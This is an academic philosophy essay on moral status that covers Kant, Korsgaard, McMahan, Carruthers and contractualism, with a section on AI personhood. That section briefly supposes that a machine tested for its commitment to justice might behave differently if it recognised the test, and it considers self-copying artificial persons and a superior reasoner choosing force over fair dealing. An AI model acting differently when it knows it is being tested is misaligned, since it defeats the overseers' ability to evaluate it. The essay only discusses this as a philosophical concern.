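Kant ascribes a "rational predisposition" to every human being (6:376, quoted in Tizzard 2017). On this theory, a man who has never reasoned has a capacity he can't use, like a pianist in handcuffs, whereas a dog lacks the capacity. Kant could therefore deny that any human being lacks rational nature, and so reject a premise of the argument from marginal cases.

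Little of the biology behind Kant's predispositions is still accepted. Our distant ancestors couldn't reason, and their descendants came to do so by small steps, so reason did develop out of lesser abilities. McMahan accepts this but still thinks that our capacities may now differ in kind from those of animals. If lesser abilities can turn into reason over many generations, they could presumably do so in a single childhood. Genes also differ from Kant's predispositions because a mutation can remove an ability altogether. Some people have genetic conditions that prevent the brain from forming the structures that reasoning needs, and they don't seem to have anything that corresponds to an unused ability to reason. A healthy newborn's brain is already developing towards reasoning, but this looks like a strong form of potential rather than reason itself.

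A Kantian could keep the claim about freedom without the biology. But if we can't observe freedom, no brain scan could show that a chimpanzee or the man lacks it. McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, raises similar questions about the soul, which would distinguish humans from animals if all humans and no animals had one. He asks how we know that animals don't have souls, when souls first appeared in evolution, and what happens to an embryo's soul if the embryo splits into twins. He doubts that anyone can answer these questions satisfactorily, and claims about a hidden predisposition to freedom are not much easier to defend.

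### Life stages and defects

Korsgaard reaches nearly the same conclusion as Kant without relying on his biology. In her view, most of the humans people call nonrational are rational beings whose reason hasn't developed or doesn't work. She therefore denies that a Kantian must put infants and impaired people in the same class as nonrational animals, though she thinks that animals have moral standing too.

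She argues that an infant is a human being at an early stage of life, not a separate kind of being, and that standing belongs to the subject of the whole life rather than to any stage of it. She calls this subject "atemporal" because we aren't considering what they are like at any particular moment. We already think this way about short interruptions. A surgeon owes respect to a patient under anaesthetic, even though the patient can't assess reasons until it wears off.

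Korsgaard's view seems to improve on Kahn's view that neglecting your grandmother when she has dementia wrongs the woman she used to be. On Korsgaard's view, she is still the same person she was when she was lucid, so if she is thirsty now, you owe it to her to give her water.

The same argument covers a healthy baby, because she will reason for most of her life. But it assumes that the baby and the later adult are the same subject in a sense that matters morally. Korsgaard claims this only for creatures with enough psychological unity over time, and McMahan would say that a newborn has very little unity with her later self. The argument also doesn't cover a baby who dies after two weeks, or the man who could never reason, because neither reasons at any stage of life.

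For humans who can't reason, she relies on the idea of a defect. She argues that a creature's parts work together in a particular way, so we couldn't remove reason and leave everything else as it was. A sheep gets along well without reason because its instincts guide it to grass and away from wolves. A human being works partly by reasoning, and one who can't reason doesn't live well by instinct instead. She therefore sees an impaired human as a rational being who can't function properly, much as a car with no engine is a broken car rather than a cart. In her view, being unable to reason doesn't make someone a different kind of creature, though it can affect how we should treat them. We don't ask a baby to consent to a vaccination, and someone with advanced dementia may need other people to manage her money.

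She seems right about instinct. McMahan himself notes that animals have the instincts to survive on their own, while humans with comparable mental abilities depend entirely on other people, though he adds that domesticated animals depend on us too. Dependence gives us a reason to look after someone, but it isn't obvious that it also calls for the respect we owe to beings who reason.

### Why should the kind matter?

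McMahan rejects every argument of this type because he accepts what the philosopher James Rachels called moral individualism. On this view, how we may treat someone depends on that individual's own characteristics and not on the groups they belong to. McMahan makes an exception for some special relationships, so a parent can owe more to their own child than to someone else's. But he thinks a relationship gives reasons only to the people in it, so reasons that apply to everyone must come from the individual's intrinsic properties.

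McMahan argues against what he calls the "nature-of-the-kind argument", versions of which he finds in Carl Cohen, John Finnis and T. M. Scanlon. Cohen says that people whose disabilities prevent them from functioning as moral agents remain in the moral community because "the issue is one of kind". McMahan replies that a feature can be typical of a species without being part of the nature of a member who lacks it. Most humans have cerebral hemispheres, for example, but an anencephalic infant does not. The infant may still be human by descent, but that doesn't mean it has hemispheres "by nature".

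He suspects people like the argument because they normally use it to raise someone's status, so he invents a case in which it lowers someone's. Suppose the doctrine of original sin is true and every human being deserves hell unless Jesus saves them. God creates one woman without original sin, and she has never heard of Jesus. If we should judge individuals by their kind, God ought to send her to hell with the rest. But most people would expect a just God to consider whether she herself was sinful.

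An individual animal might be able to reason even though its species can't. McMahan imagines a "Superchimp", a chimpanzee whose genes scientists have altered so that it thinks and feels at about the level of a ten-year-old child. If moral status depends on a being's kind, the Superchimp has the same status as any other chimpanzee, despite its abilities. A New York appeals court came close to this position in 2014, when it refused to recognise a captive chimpanzee's right not to be unlawfully detained. Bauer and Svolba report the court's reasoning that chimpanzees can't bear legal duties, whereas humans who can't bear them still have rights because human beings "collectively" can. A Superchimp that could bear some duties would apparently still be denied the right, since chimpanzees collectively can't. Such animals may one day exist. In *Moral Status of Cognitively Enhanced Monkeys and Other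 Novel Beings*, Arnason considers how neuroscientists might come to give research monkeys human-like mental capacities.

McMahan continues the story to test whether misfortune should be judged by what is normal for one's species. A brain injury reduces the Superchimp to the level of an ordinary chimpanzee. This seems terrible for it, as a similar injury would be for a human child. But if misfortune means falling short of what is normal for one's species, the injured Superchimp is no more unfortunate than any other chimpanzee.

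Suppose that Superchimps pass on their intelligence and eventually outnumber ordinary chimpanzees. The norm would rise, and ordinary chimpanzees would count as defective even though they hadn't changed. Calling the Superchimps a new species would avoid this result, but McMahan points out that if a large inherited gain in intelligence creates a new species, an equally large inherited loss should too. Some impaired humans would then not belong to our species.

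The Superchimp is a bigger problem for Cohen than for Korsgaard. Korsgaard identifies rational beings by how they function, and she allows that some other species might turn out to be rational. So she can plausibly say that the Superchimp is a rational being and that the injury makes it a damaged one. She has more difficulty with the man who never could reason. If we work out how he functions from his own genes and brain, we will probably conclude that he never had the potential to reason. If we work it out from his species, we are judging him by what is normal for other people, and we should then judge the Superchimp by what is normal for other chimpanzees. To count both as rational beings, she seems to need the individual standard for the Superchimp and the species standard for the man.

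She could point out that the rest of his body, including his hands and speech organs, suits a life guided by reason, as does a long human childhood. This may well show that something went wrong in his development, but we would still need to know why the life he might have had should determine what we owe him now.

The nature-of-the-kind argument also protects more beings than many of its defenders want. McMahan observes that many people regard profoundly impaired adults as inviolable but also accept late abortions. Yet a conscious fetus belongs to the human species too, and it usually has the potential for reason, which the impaired adults lack. Judith Jarvis Thomson's defence of abortion might seem to reconcile these views, since it holds that a woman needn't let a fetus use her body even if it has full moral status. McMahan objects that whenever this argument would allow a woman to have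 an abortion, it would also allow her to do something that caused her child lifelong pain, provided that the injury served her purpose equally well and was better for the fetus than death.

### Is it enough that his condition is a misfortune?

A defender of kinds might say that the man has suffered a misfortune and the dog hasn't. McMahan isn't sure that the man has. He imagines two infants who will never develop beyond their present mental level, one because of brain damage and the other because of a congenital condition. On the account he finds most plausible, only the brain-damaged infant is unfortunate, because only that infant ever had the potential for more. He admits that this can seem arbitrary when we compare the two. But if doctors could help only one, he thinks it would be more important to repair the damaged brain than to enlarge the other. Grau, in *McMahan on Speciesism and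 Deprivation*, argues that McMahan's own theory can give species a larger role than he realises. The theory already lets us compare someone with others to some extent when we judge whether they are deprived, and Grau thinks that we could compare them with their species.

Even if the man's condition is a misfortune, Bauer and Svolba doubt that this affects his moral status. His bad luck doesn't make a painful experiment hurt him more. They also consider the principle that we may not use someone in a way that would have been wrong without the misfortune. Suppose a researcher agrees that his condition is a tragedy and proposes to make the best of it by testing drugs on him. If the proposal appals us, it is because we already think he has a right not to be used, so that right can't come from his misfortune.

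### Could it have been me?

Bauer and Svolba think a social contract can explain the difference between the man and the dog. Like Rawls, they imagine people who choose the rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they will have in it. These people are rational and self-interested, so they will give rights to anyone in whom they can recognise themselves. They can recognise themselves in someone by imagining living that life, for example as a pharaoh worrying about the Nile. They can also do so by seeing that with different luck they would have been in someone's position, even if they can't imagine what it is like.

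Bauer and Svolba argue that we can't imagine being a cat, because we only imagine a rational mind in a cat's body. For the same reason, we can't imagine being a human without reason. But a car crash could put any of us in that condition, whereas no bad luck could have made us cats. The contract therefore protects a human without reason but not a cat. It would also protect intelligent Martians, whose lives we can imagine, so it doesn't favour humans just for being human. Animals left out of the contract still have some protection, because Bauer and Svolba distinguish justice from the rest of morality and think that animals' capacity to suffer gives us serious duties towards them.

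The car crash is a better example for people who lose their reason than for people who never could reason. Bauer and Svolba say that I could have been one of the latter if my chromosomes had been slightly different. McMahan argues that some genetic differences would have produced someone else. Bauer and Svolba answer that identity doesn't matter here, because I would still want to protect the embryo that became me against a worse fate. This is reasonable if the danger was a lack of oxygen at birth. But if someone's condition was in their chromosomes from conception, the embryo that became me was never in danger of it.

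Self-interest may also give the man less protection than we expect. Suppose one person in 1,000 can never reason, and the organs of each could save five others. Behind the veil, I have one chance in 1,000 of being killed for my organs and five chances in 1,000 of being saved by somebody else's. I might find a similar gamble with healthy people's organs attractive, which is a problem for any contract based on self-interest. But the gamble here would attract me more if I thought a life without reason was less of a loss. The man's rights would also depend on what rational people fear for themselves, much as the good treatment of Kant's dog depends on our concern for our own character.

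### Normal members of a less rational kind

The appeal to species membership is meant to help those who fall below the norm of a rational species. Compared with a superior reasoner, humans would be normal members of a less rational species. Ann, with her 12 points of rational capacity, isn't damaged or undeveloped, and nobody could say that she should have had 10,000. If belonging to a species that can reason at all is enough for standing, she has it, but she can reason herself and so doesn't need the argument.

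If more rational kinds have a higher status, the argument counts against Ann. McMahan calls members of such kinds "supra-persons" and points out that if species mattered to moral status, their species could be a reason to rank them above us. He also notes that a severely impaired supra-person might have a mind just like a normal human adult's. Anyone who ranks the impaired man above a chimpanzee because of his kind should apparently rank this being above Ann, even though the two think equally well. A moral individualist would treat them as equals.

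Ann couldn't appeal to the bond between members of a species either. Scanlon suggests that we have a strong reason to treat impaired humans as we treat other people because they are "of human born". McMahan replies that a bond between humans would give Martians no such reason, except perhaps an indirect one like our reason to be considerate towards other people's pets.

Her status could also depend on how we classify the superior beings. If they were enhanced humans who still interbred with the rest of us, she would belong to their species and could claim its status, though she fell far below its norm. If they counted as a new species, she would lose that claim, even though neither she nor they would be any different. McMahan finds it odd that we might need a biologist to tell us the moral status of such beings. In McMahan's earlier article, colonists on a distant planet learn that everyone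 on Earth has become far more intelligent. He doubts that the colonists would think they had suddenly become unfortunate, and it would be at least as strange if the news changed how much their lives counted.

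## Must a being be able to reciprocate to be owed anything?

Many philosophers think that what we owe someone depends on a relationship in which each side accepts limits on how it treats the other, rather than on supposedly intrinsic facts such as potential or species membership. On this view, a dog can't make an agreement or hold itself to one, so we would owe it nothing, or at least nothing as a matter of justice. Korsgaard calls this a "reciprocity argument" and distinguishes several versions. In some, duties come from a bargain that benefits both sides. In Kant's, they come from laws that rational beings make together. Both kinds exclude the dog, but they have different implications for rational beings who are very weak, and so for how a superior reasoner would have to treat us.

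### Duties as a bargain

The simplest bargain is that I won't attack you if you won't attack me. Thomas Hobbes thought that people without a government would set one up for a similar reason, since life without one is dangerous and short. David Gauthier's more recent theory also starts from self-interest. Korsgaard asks why we have a duty to keep the bargain. The duty can't come from the bargain, because the bargain binds us only if we already have a duty to keep bargains. A bargainer can answer that keeping it is in our interest, but this may be true only while the other side can make us regret breaking it.

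David Hume accepts a conclusion of this kind in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagines creatures who live among us and can reason, but are so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. "The laws of humanity", meaning kindness, would require us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us, and they could own nothing. Our relationship with them would be "absolute command on the one side, and servile obedience on the other", which Hume does not count as society. He adds that this is plainly our situation with regard to animals.

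Hume imagines creatures that are rational but much weaker than us. He doesn't think we may do whatever we like to them, but he thinks they couldn't demand kindness as their right, because they lack power. He argues that justice exists only because it is useful, and that between such unequal parties it would be "totally useless". This is true only if we consider just its usefulness to the strong, since a rule against taking the creatures' food would be extremely useful to the creatures. Hume needs a reason to ignore their benefit, and the only one he offers is that taking the food would never cause us any inconvenience.

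Hume also mentions two human cases. Europeans thought themselves so superior to American Indians that they abandoned justice, and even kindness, towards them. In many countries men have reduced women to something like slavery, though he thinks women usually have enough charm to break up the men's alliance. His wording suggests that the Europeans only imagined so wide a gap, but if they had been right, his theory would apparently have released them from justice. Korsgaard gives a modern example, in which a few people control the only weapon that can destroy major cities and use it to blackmail everyone else. They no longer gain by cooperating, so by Hume's argument they owe nobody justice, but most of us would say they are behaving very unjustly.

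### Duties as joint lawmaking

Kant thought we couldn't owe animals anything because they take no part in making moral laws with us. If you and I promise to meet for lunch tomorrow, then on Kant's account, as Korsgaard explains it, we have made a law together that neither of us can repeal alone. If I would rather go swimming, I have to ask you. Kant explains duties that nobody promised in a similar way. He thinks every rational choice presupposes that rational beings are ends in themselves. All rational beings therefore together will the law that they be treated as ends, and each can hold the others to it.

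This doesn't depend on strength. I can make a promise to someone who could never punish me for breaking it. The people with the weapon would still owe the rest of us justice, because Kant's argument concerns everyone's freedom rather than everyone's advantage, and they can't claim a right for themselves without upholding other people's rights. The table shows whom each kind of reciprocity includes on its own.

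| Who we are dealing with | Bargain | Joint lawmaking |
|---|---|---|
| A rational stranger about as strong as we are | Included | Included |
| Hume's weak but rational creatures | Left out | Included |
| A strong, clever being with no capacity for morality | Included while the deal pays | Left out |
| A newborn baby | Left out | Left out |
| A dog | Left out | Left out |

### Can a contract keep every human in?

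Peter Carruthers, in *The Animals Issue*, accepts the last row and tries to change the one above it. He assumes that most animals have conscious feelings and can suffer, but thinks they lack rational agency, the ability to govern one's behaviour by universal rules and to think about what would happen if most people followed a given rule. He takes morality to be the rules that rational agents would agree on, so rational Martians would have full standing. The agents might choose the rules behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. Or, as T. M. Scanlon proposes, they might know exactly who they are, and each could veto any rule that they could reasonably reject. This view borrows from both kinds of reciprocity, because the agents mostly look after their own interests, as bargainers do, but each has an equal say, however weak.

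Babies and senile old people have no veto over the rules. In an earlier book chapter, *Contractualism and Animals*, Carruthers considers several ways to protect them. Rawls lets the people behind the veil choose on behalf of family lines, so they would protect their descendants. But this doesn't work in Scanlon's version of contractualism, since some people know that they will never have children. Someone might also reject rules that would leave them unprotected if they became senile. Carruthers answers that some people would rather be killed quickly at that stage, and he doubts that the senile person would still be the same person.

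One of his two other arguments is a slippery slope. No sharp boundary separates a baby from an adult, or a forgetful old person from a senile one. A theory could give people rights in proportion to their reason without contradicting itself, but most people aren't theorists, and unscrupulous people would use the rule to take rights away from anyone they called stupid or deviant. He thinks leaving out animals carries no such danger, because there is a sharp boundary between humans and other species.

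Carruthers's other argument is that people must be able to live with the rules. We care about our children and aged parents as much as we care about anything, so it wouldn't be enough to protect a baby as its parents' property. If your Mercedes is blocking the entrance to a mine and I would otherwise be trapped inside for five days, I may wreck the car, even if my life isn't in danger. No parent could accept the same reasoning about a child. If the state could use babies in painful experiments and pay the parents compensation, the parents would resist with violence. Rational agents would foresee this and give every human the same basic protection. Carruthers insists that babies would then have moral standing just as adults do, not a second-class kind, and that their basic rights would be similar, though for a different reason. The rights needn't be identical, since a right to autonomy would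 make little sense for a baby.

An obvious objection is that many societies have practised infanticide without collapsing. He replies that custom and religion kept those societies stable, as they no longer could in ours, and that people close to starvation may have had little choice. The reply is fair, but it doesn't help a baby whom nobody loves. No one would fight for her, so the argument from stability gives the agents little reason to protect her. Her protection has to depend on the slippery slope argument, which rests on a prediction about how people would abuse a rule.

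Carruthers describes a case that is awkward for his own view. Astrid leaves Earth forever in a private rocket with her grandfather, who becomes senile on the way. Out of boredom, she throws darts at him. Carruthers can say that a rule protecting all humans covers the grandfather wherever he is. But we adopted that rule to keep the peace on Earth, which is a strange reason to give Astrid for not throwing darts at him.

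Attachment to pets raises a similar worry. Carruthers says it is rarely as deep as attachment to relatives and may not be part of human nature. He also says we might reasonably arrange society so that people don't form attachments that interfere with correct moral decisions. If it were as easy to stop parents from loving their babies, the argument would apparently let us do that too. Carruthers thinks torturing a cat is wrong because it shows a cruel character. This resembles Kant's indirect duty, except that Carruthers limits it to cultures like ours, where people's attitudes to animal and human suffering go together. In a culture without pets, he thinks, someone who slowly strangled a dog to improve the taste of the meat wouldn't be displaying cruelty.

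### Trustees for those who can't speak

A more direct way to include beings that can't assess principles themselves is to let trustees object on their behalf, an idea Scanlon has considered. If we proposed a rule allowing painful tests of shampoo on dogs, their trustee could object that the dogs would lose a great deal and we would gain very little. A trustee could also represent the unloved baby, whether or not anyone would fight for her.

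Carruthers objects that we would have no motive to appoint someone to represent animals unless we already believed that animals deserved protection, but the contract is supposed to produce our moral beliefs, not start from them. He adds in *Contractualism and Animals* that if dogs can have representatives, it's unclear why plants, mountains and ancient buildings can't.

Mountains aren't much of a problem, because a trustee has to ask how things look from the being's own point of view, and a mountain doesn't have one. The charge of circularity is more serious, but it also applies to Carruthers. He gives every rational agent a veto, including those too weak to insist on one. Someone who thinks of morality as a bargain could ask why weak agents should get a veto, unless we already believe they deserve protection. Carruthers says we can't adopt a rule that favours men over women, since women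 would veto it, but that we have no such reason to avoid rules that favour humans over animals. That is true, but only because he has given a veto to women and not to animals.

Carruthers could answer that morality is the attempt to justify ourselves to others who can accept or reject what we say, an idea he thinks is innate because it helped our species to survive. Even if he is right about the idea's origin, we can still ask whether we should extend it. The philosopher Alastair Norcross argues that all the well-known versions of social contract theory beg the question against animals. That seems right about Carruthers's version, though a contract with trustees begs the question in their favour. Either way, we have to decide who counts before we can draw up the contract.

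### Making a law and being protected by it

Animal Ethics, an advocacy organisation, distinguishes between who can draw up a contract and whom it can protect. The people who draw it up must be able to understand its terms, but it doesn't follow that the terms can protect only them. Six-year-olds and tourists can't vote, for example, but the law against assault protects them.

Korsgaard uses Kant's own theory to make a similar point about morality. Kant thinks that a moral law binds me only because I give it to myself. Your choices can therefore place me under an obligation only because my own will includes a law that I should respect them. That law might also cover beings that took no part in making it. A dog can't bind me through its will, because it can't make demands in the name of a law, but Korsgaard thinks it can still bind me "through its nature" if my law protects beings of its kind.

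Kant might say that I would then owe the duty to myself, because I made the law. Korsgaard grants that there is something right in this. But if making the law meant that I owed the duty only to myself, I would owe nothing to other people either. One remaining difference is that you can release me from our agreement to have lunch, while a dog can't release me from anything. A baby can't either, and that seems a poor reason to think we owe the baby nothing.

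Protection doesn't require reciprocity, but this doesn't explain why lawmakers must protect anyone besides themselves. If voters changed the law against assault so that it no longer protected anyone under eighteen, they might break no rule about how to pass laws, but we would still think they had wronged the children. Carruthers would warn the voters to expect riots, which makes the children's safety depend on how adults would react. Korsgaard answers that lawmakers must protect others because, in pursuing anything that is good for them, they already treat the good of every being with interests as important. If that argument fails, her distinction between making a law and being protected by it shows only that we could protect animals, not that we must.

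### Rawls's two moral powers and artificial persons

Rawls's idea of a citizen is close to that of a joint lawmaker. He thinks citizens have two moral powers. One is a sense of justice, the capacity to understand, apply and act from fair terms of cooperation. The other is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, meaning an idea of what makes one's life worthwhile. Citizens need both powers to have aims of their own to advance by cooperating and to see that other people's claims have independent force. Rawls doesn't require much of either power, but he was unsure how to extend the theory to people with severe impairments, and he thought we owe animals compassion rather than justice.

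Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, apply this standard to AI systems. They set the bar for personhood at the minimum of both powers that a being needs to cooperate fully as a member of society. A system would have to last long enough to keep commitments and pursue aims, but it wouldn't have to be more intelligent than an ordinary human. They also argue that it could be a person without being sentient.

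The hardest requirement for such a system to meet is acting from principles of justice, not merely in line with them. A bargainer obeys the rules while doing so serves its interests and breaks them when it no longer does. Rawls wanted citizens who would keep to fair terms even when breaking them would serve their interests. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think the reliability of the commitment matters here, not what it feels like, and that we could test a machine for it more thoroughly than a person. For example, we could simulate many political situations and see whether the machine treats the minority fairly when it is in the majority. They acknowledge that a machine might behave differently if it recognised the test.

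They don't think present systems meet the standard. Language models can analyse moral questions well but don't act on their analysis consistently, and they can't yet pursue an idea of a good life over many years as a person does. They also doubt that the two powers will emerge by themselves, and expect that someone would have to build them in deliberately.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar defend their claim about sentience by imagining machines that have both powers, obey the law and help to produce a society's wealth, but are refused any share of it because they don't feel anything. The machines could argue with us as well as any citizen, but no argument would help them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think this violates the idea of fair cooperation. They also imagine giving such a machine the faint sentience of a shrimp while changing nothing else about it. If persons must be sentient, this tiny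 change would turn something with the moral status of a chair into a full citizen.

The shrimp example is less decisive than it looks, because a small addition can matter a great deal when everything else is in place, as a spark does in an engine. A critic could say that the two powers deserve respect only in a being for whom something is at stake. The paper's reply is that an artist may care about the work and not about being happy, and we still respect the artist's aims. But the artist can be hurt and disappointed, so the comparison doesn't show that aims would deserve the same respect in something that can't. The paper's view also leads to an uncomfortable ranking, since we could owe justice to an unfeeling machine but only compassion to a dog in pain.

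### When the other side is stronger

If what we are owed depends on a bargain, our safety depends on whether a superior reasoner gains more by trading with us than by using force. Suppose it would gain 40 units by trading and only 30 by force, because we would resist. It then has a reason to deal fairly. If our resistance weakens so that it could gain 50 by force, that reason disappears, even though we reason as well as before. If it comes to need nothing from us, we are like Hume's weak creatures and can hope only for gentle treatment. Hume also imagines a being that could survive and reproduce entirely alone, and concludes that no tie of nature or interest would bind it to anyone.

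Rawls's theory doesn't fully avoid this problem, because he follows Hume in thinking that justice applies under certain conditions. One is that people have roughly similar powers, so that no one can dominate the rest. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that even an artificial person with only human-level abilities might not meet this condition, since it could copy itself easily and last indefinitely. It could cooperate with us but might not need to, and it would be unclear how many votes it should have after making 1,000 copies of itself. They conclude that we would need new principles of justice for a society with such different members, though they think the artificial persons would still have valid claims on us.

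On Kant's version, a superior reasoner would have to ask only whether we can take part in making laws. Ann, with her 12 points of rational capacity, can make a promise, keep it when she would rather not, and object to terms she finds unfair, no matter how far the other side outclasses her. Buchanan's idea that persons can hold each other accountable suggests the same conclusion. Joint lawmaking also requires more of the strong than kindness. As Korsgaard explains, Kant thinks one person's complete dependence on another's good will is wrong even if the stronger one never abuses it. A superior reasoner that left all our property alone would still dominate us if we kept that property only by its permission. Kant's remedy is a system of enforceable law, but it's hard to see who could enforce a law against such a being.

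This protection gives us a claim only against beings that moral law can bind. A superior reasoner with no capacity for morality would owe us nothing, just as a tiger doesn't. Even if moral law could bind the reasoner, we might not understand the laws it proposed. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar worry that humans would understand very little of what an artificial person could reasonably reject, while a system trained on a vast amount of human writing might understand our position rather well. But taking part doesn't require equal understanding. A patient who can't follow the surgeon's reasoning can still refuse the operation, and the surgeon's greater knowledge doesn't cancel the refusal.

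## Why does Korsgaard hold that animals are ends in themselves?

Rational beings could make moral laws that protect animals, even though animals can't help make them. Korsgaard thinks they must make such laws, because choosing anything for their own good commits them to treating the good of animals as important. If she is right, Kant's argument for respecting persons also shows that a dog is an end in itself, and Kant was wrong about what follows from it. Korsgaard first gave the argument in her 2004 lecture and works it out most fully in chapter 8 of her 2018 book, also called *Fellow Creatures*.

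### The argument

Some readers think Kant simply asserts that reason gives a being a special worth, which sheep don't have. Korsgaard objects that this wouldn't explain why we should respect the being's choices. People who believed that a prince embodied their god might guard and cherish him all his life without once letting him do what he wanted. She adds that Kant doesn't think we can see directly which things have value in themselves. His usual method is to ask what we have to presuppose in order to think or act rationally at all. So she asks what we presuppose about ourselves when we make an ordinary choice, and her answer goes roughly as follows:

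1. A rational being can't decide to pursue something unless she thinks it is good, and good absolutely, so that everyone has some reason to value her getting it.
2. Most of the things we pursue aren't good in themselves. They are only good for us, because we like them or they make us happy.
3. We pursue them anyway, so we treat what is good for us as good absolutely.
4. To treat what is good for someone as good absolutely, just because it is good for them, is to treat them as an end in itself. So each of us takes herself to be an end in itself.
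5. We do this as beings for whom things can be good or bad, and not as beings who can make moral laws.
6. Things can be good or bad for animals too.
7. So consistency requires us to treat animals as ends in themselves.

Suppose you run for a train because you want to spend the day at the seaside. You want to go because you like it there, not because you think the seaside has some special value that requires your presence. You expect the other passengers not to block the door without a good reason, and perhaps even to hold it open. Korsgaard thinks that in expecting this you treat your own enjoyment as something that gives other people reasons. They needn't like the seaside, and their reasons may be weak, but on her view they have some reason to want you to get there. She calls something "good absolutely" when it gives other people reasons in this way. She thinks that whatever is good must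 be good for someone, so the phrase doesn't refer to a value that would exist even if nobody cared about anything.

She also uses "good for" to mean good from a being's own point of view. Riding the brakes is bad for a car, but only because people want the car to work. Rain is good for weeds whatever people want, but weeds have no point of view from which rain could seem good or bad. An animal has one because it can like and dislike things, and be happy or suffer. Step 6 therefore covers only sentient beings. Biologists count sponges as animals, but if sponges feel nothing, the argument does not show that we have duties to them.

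### The vegetable garden

On Korsgaard's reading, Kant accepts the first four steps and goes wrong at the fifth. He assumes that because only rational beings have to think of themselves as ends, they must do so as rational beings. She tests this assumption with the example of someone who decides to grow vegetables.

When you decide to weed the garden regularly, you make a kind of law for yourself. You may leave the weeds to go to a friend who falls ill, but if you meant to weed only when you felt like it, you never really decided to weed. You also have to do something now for your future self, such as buying knee pads. When you go out to weed on a cold morning because you decided to, you respect your own autonomy by obeying a law that you made.

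Your original decision can't have rested on this kind of respect, because there was no law to obey until you had decided. Perhaps you wanted fresh tomatoes, or liked the idea of working outdoors. According to Korsgaard, your only reason to treat the garden as good absolutely was that it would be good for you. So the relevant fact about you was that things can be good or bad for you. This is also true of a rabbit, even though it can't decide to plant a garden.

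She concludes that "end in itself" has two senses, which Kant thought were equivalent. A being is an end in itself in the active sense if its choices can oblige others to respect them or help carry them out. It is an end in itself in the passive sense if others must treat what is good for it as good absolutely. Suppose your neighbour leaves a warm flat for a damp cabin to write poetry. You mustn't stop her, even if the move is bad for her, because she is an active end. But she is also a passive end, so her health still matters, and you might offer to lend her a heater. A dog isn't an active end, since its choices can't oblige anyone. But if step 5 is right, it is a passive end, and you have a reason to let it in when it's cold.

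Korsgaard (2021), in *Valuing Our Humanity*, explains the difference by comparing rational beings to voters. Each has a vote on what will happen and may cast it for anything, so having a vote doesn't commit anyone to choosing their own comfort. But people generally choose things that satisfy their own needs, or the needs of those they love, and Korsgaard thinks this expresses a second claim about themselves, that their natural interests are worth supporting. Animals share many of these interests, such as avoiding pain and caring for offspring. When we pursue our own good, she writes, "we are simply doing rationally what every animal does naturally".

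### Do we have to think that our ends are good?

People sometimes seem to choose things they don't think are good. Someone may believe that a third slice of cake will only make them feel sick, and eat it anyway. Korsgaard says we have to explain weakness of will as a kind of self-deception. Kahn, in *Korsgaard's Expanded Regress Argument*, points out that this implies anyone who claims not to care that their aim is bad must be confused or lying. It is hard to believe that this is true of everyone who knowingly overeats.

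The rest of the argument may not need such a strong claim. Most of us usually think that our own good is worth pursuing, as when we take an aspirin for a headache. If step 1 is limited to that claim, the argument may well show people who think their own good matters something about animals, but it no longer shows that every possible rational being has to agree.

Kahn also doubts that we must always trace the goodness of our ends back to ourselves, as steps 2 to 4 require. A medieval theist might reasonably believe that what she pursues is good in itself, and could pursue it for that reason without attaching special importance to herself. Korsgaard would answer that we can't detect such values. Even if Korsgaard is right, the theist disagrees, and it's odd to say that the theist's choices presuppose a view she would reject. It would be more plausible to say that people who have given up the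 idea of detecting values must start from what is good or bad for them.

In a 2023 book that Kahn quotes, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum says Korsgaard's conclusion about animals doesn't need this controversial view of value. Nussbaum wants political principles that people of different religions and philosophies could accept. That is a sensible aim for lawmaking, but Kahn replies that Korsgaard is defending a complete ethical theory and that her argument would fail without this view. If a day at the seaside were good in itself, for example, you could go for that reason, and your choice would imply nothing about your own importance.

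### Why should your good matter to anyone else?

Godfrey-Smith (2021), in *Further Thoughts on Fellow Creatures*, disputes the second half of step 1, the claim that I must think everyone has some reason to value my getting what I pursue. Suppose you and a stranger are both running for the last seat on the train. Each of you can see that anyone in the other's position would want the seat, but this gives neither of you a reason to help the other get it.

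Godfrey-Smith argues that "good from everyone's point of view" can mean either that everyone is able to see why a person in my situation would want something, or that everyone has a reason to help bring it about. A reasonable choice presupposes at most the first, but Korsgaard needs the second. Similarly, I may see that your evidence justifies you in believing that someone committed a crime, while my own evidence gives me no reason to agree.

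Kahn makes a related point with a joke of Kant's, in which Francis I says that he wants whatever his brother Charles wants, and Charles wants Milan. Each king can see the appeal of having Milan, but they can't pursue it together. Korsgaard does limit what counts as absolutely good. In her book, something good for one person counts if it isn't bad for anyone else, and each person's claims must be consistent with everyone else's. Godfrey-Smith answers that two people who want to steal each other's poorly guarded possessions could each see the sense in what the other was doing without caring about the other at all. Ruling out the theft requires some concern for others that the bare idea of a reasonable choice doesn't provide.

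Korsgaard's evidence is that we expect other people not to interfere with us, and even to help when we need it. In an essay that Kahn quotes, Godfrey-Smith admits to hoping for help and being pleased to get it, but doesn't think that people have a reason to give it just because they can see that an action makes sense. Kahn suggests that Korsgaard could reply that Godfrey-Smith fails to see what his own choices imply, much as someone can accept the axioms of arithmetic without seeing everything that follows from them. This reply is weak, because Godfrey-Smith denies that choices have this implication.

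A better reply comes from Korsgaard's answer to an older objection, that I might value my own humanity and nobody else's. She thinks the objection confuses having a valuable property with having a standing. You could value and protect your own intelligence without caring about anyone else's. But if you say that you may vote because you are a citizen, you can't deny that other citizens may vote too. In her view, we claim a standing of this kind when we treat our ends as good. The comparison explains why nobody could have such a standing alone, but it doesn't establish that you claim one whenever you pursue an end. You might run for a train simply because you want to get to the seaside.

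So Godfrey-Smith is probably right that rational choice alone doesn't commit anyone to caring about others. But this is as much a problem for Kant's case for persons as for Korsgaard's case for animals. Korsgaard has defended the claim that reasons are shared in other work, and she says she is mainly addressing people who already accept that human beings have claims on each other. Since these readers already think other people's good gives them reasons, they only need an argument that this must also apply to animals. Godfrey-Smith also thinks we should greatly change how we farm and experiment on animals, though for different reasons.

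### In what capacity do we matter?

Step 5 is the most important for these readers. If they believe that other people's good matters, they have to explain what about people makes it matter, and animals may or may not share that feature.

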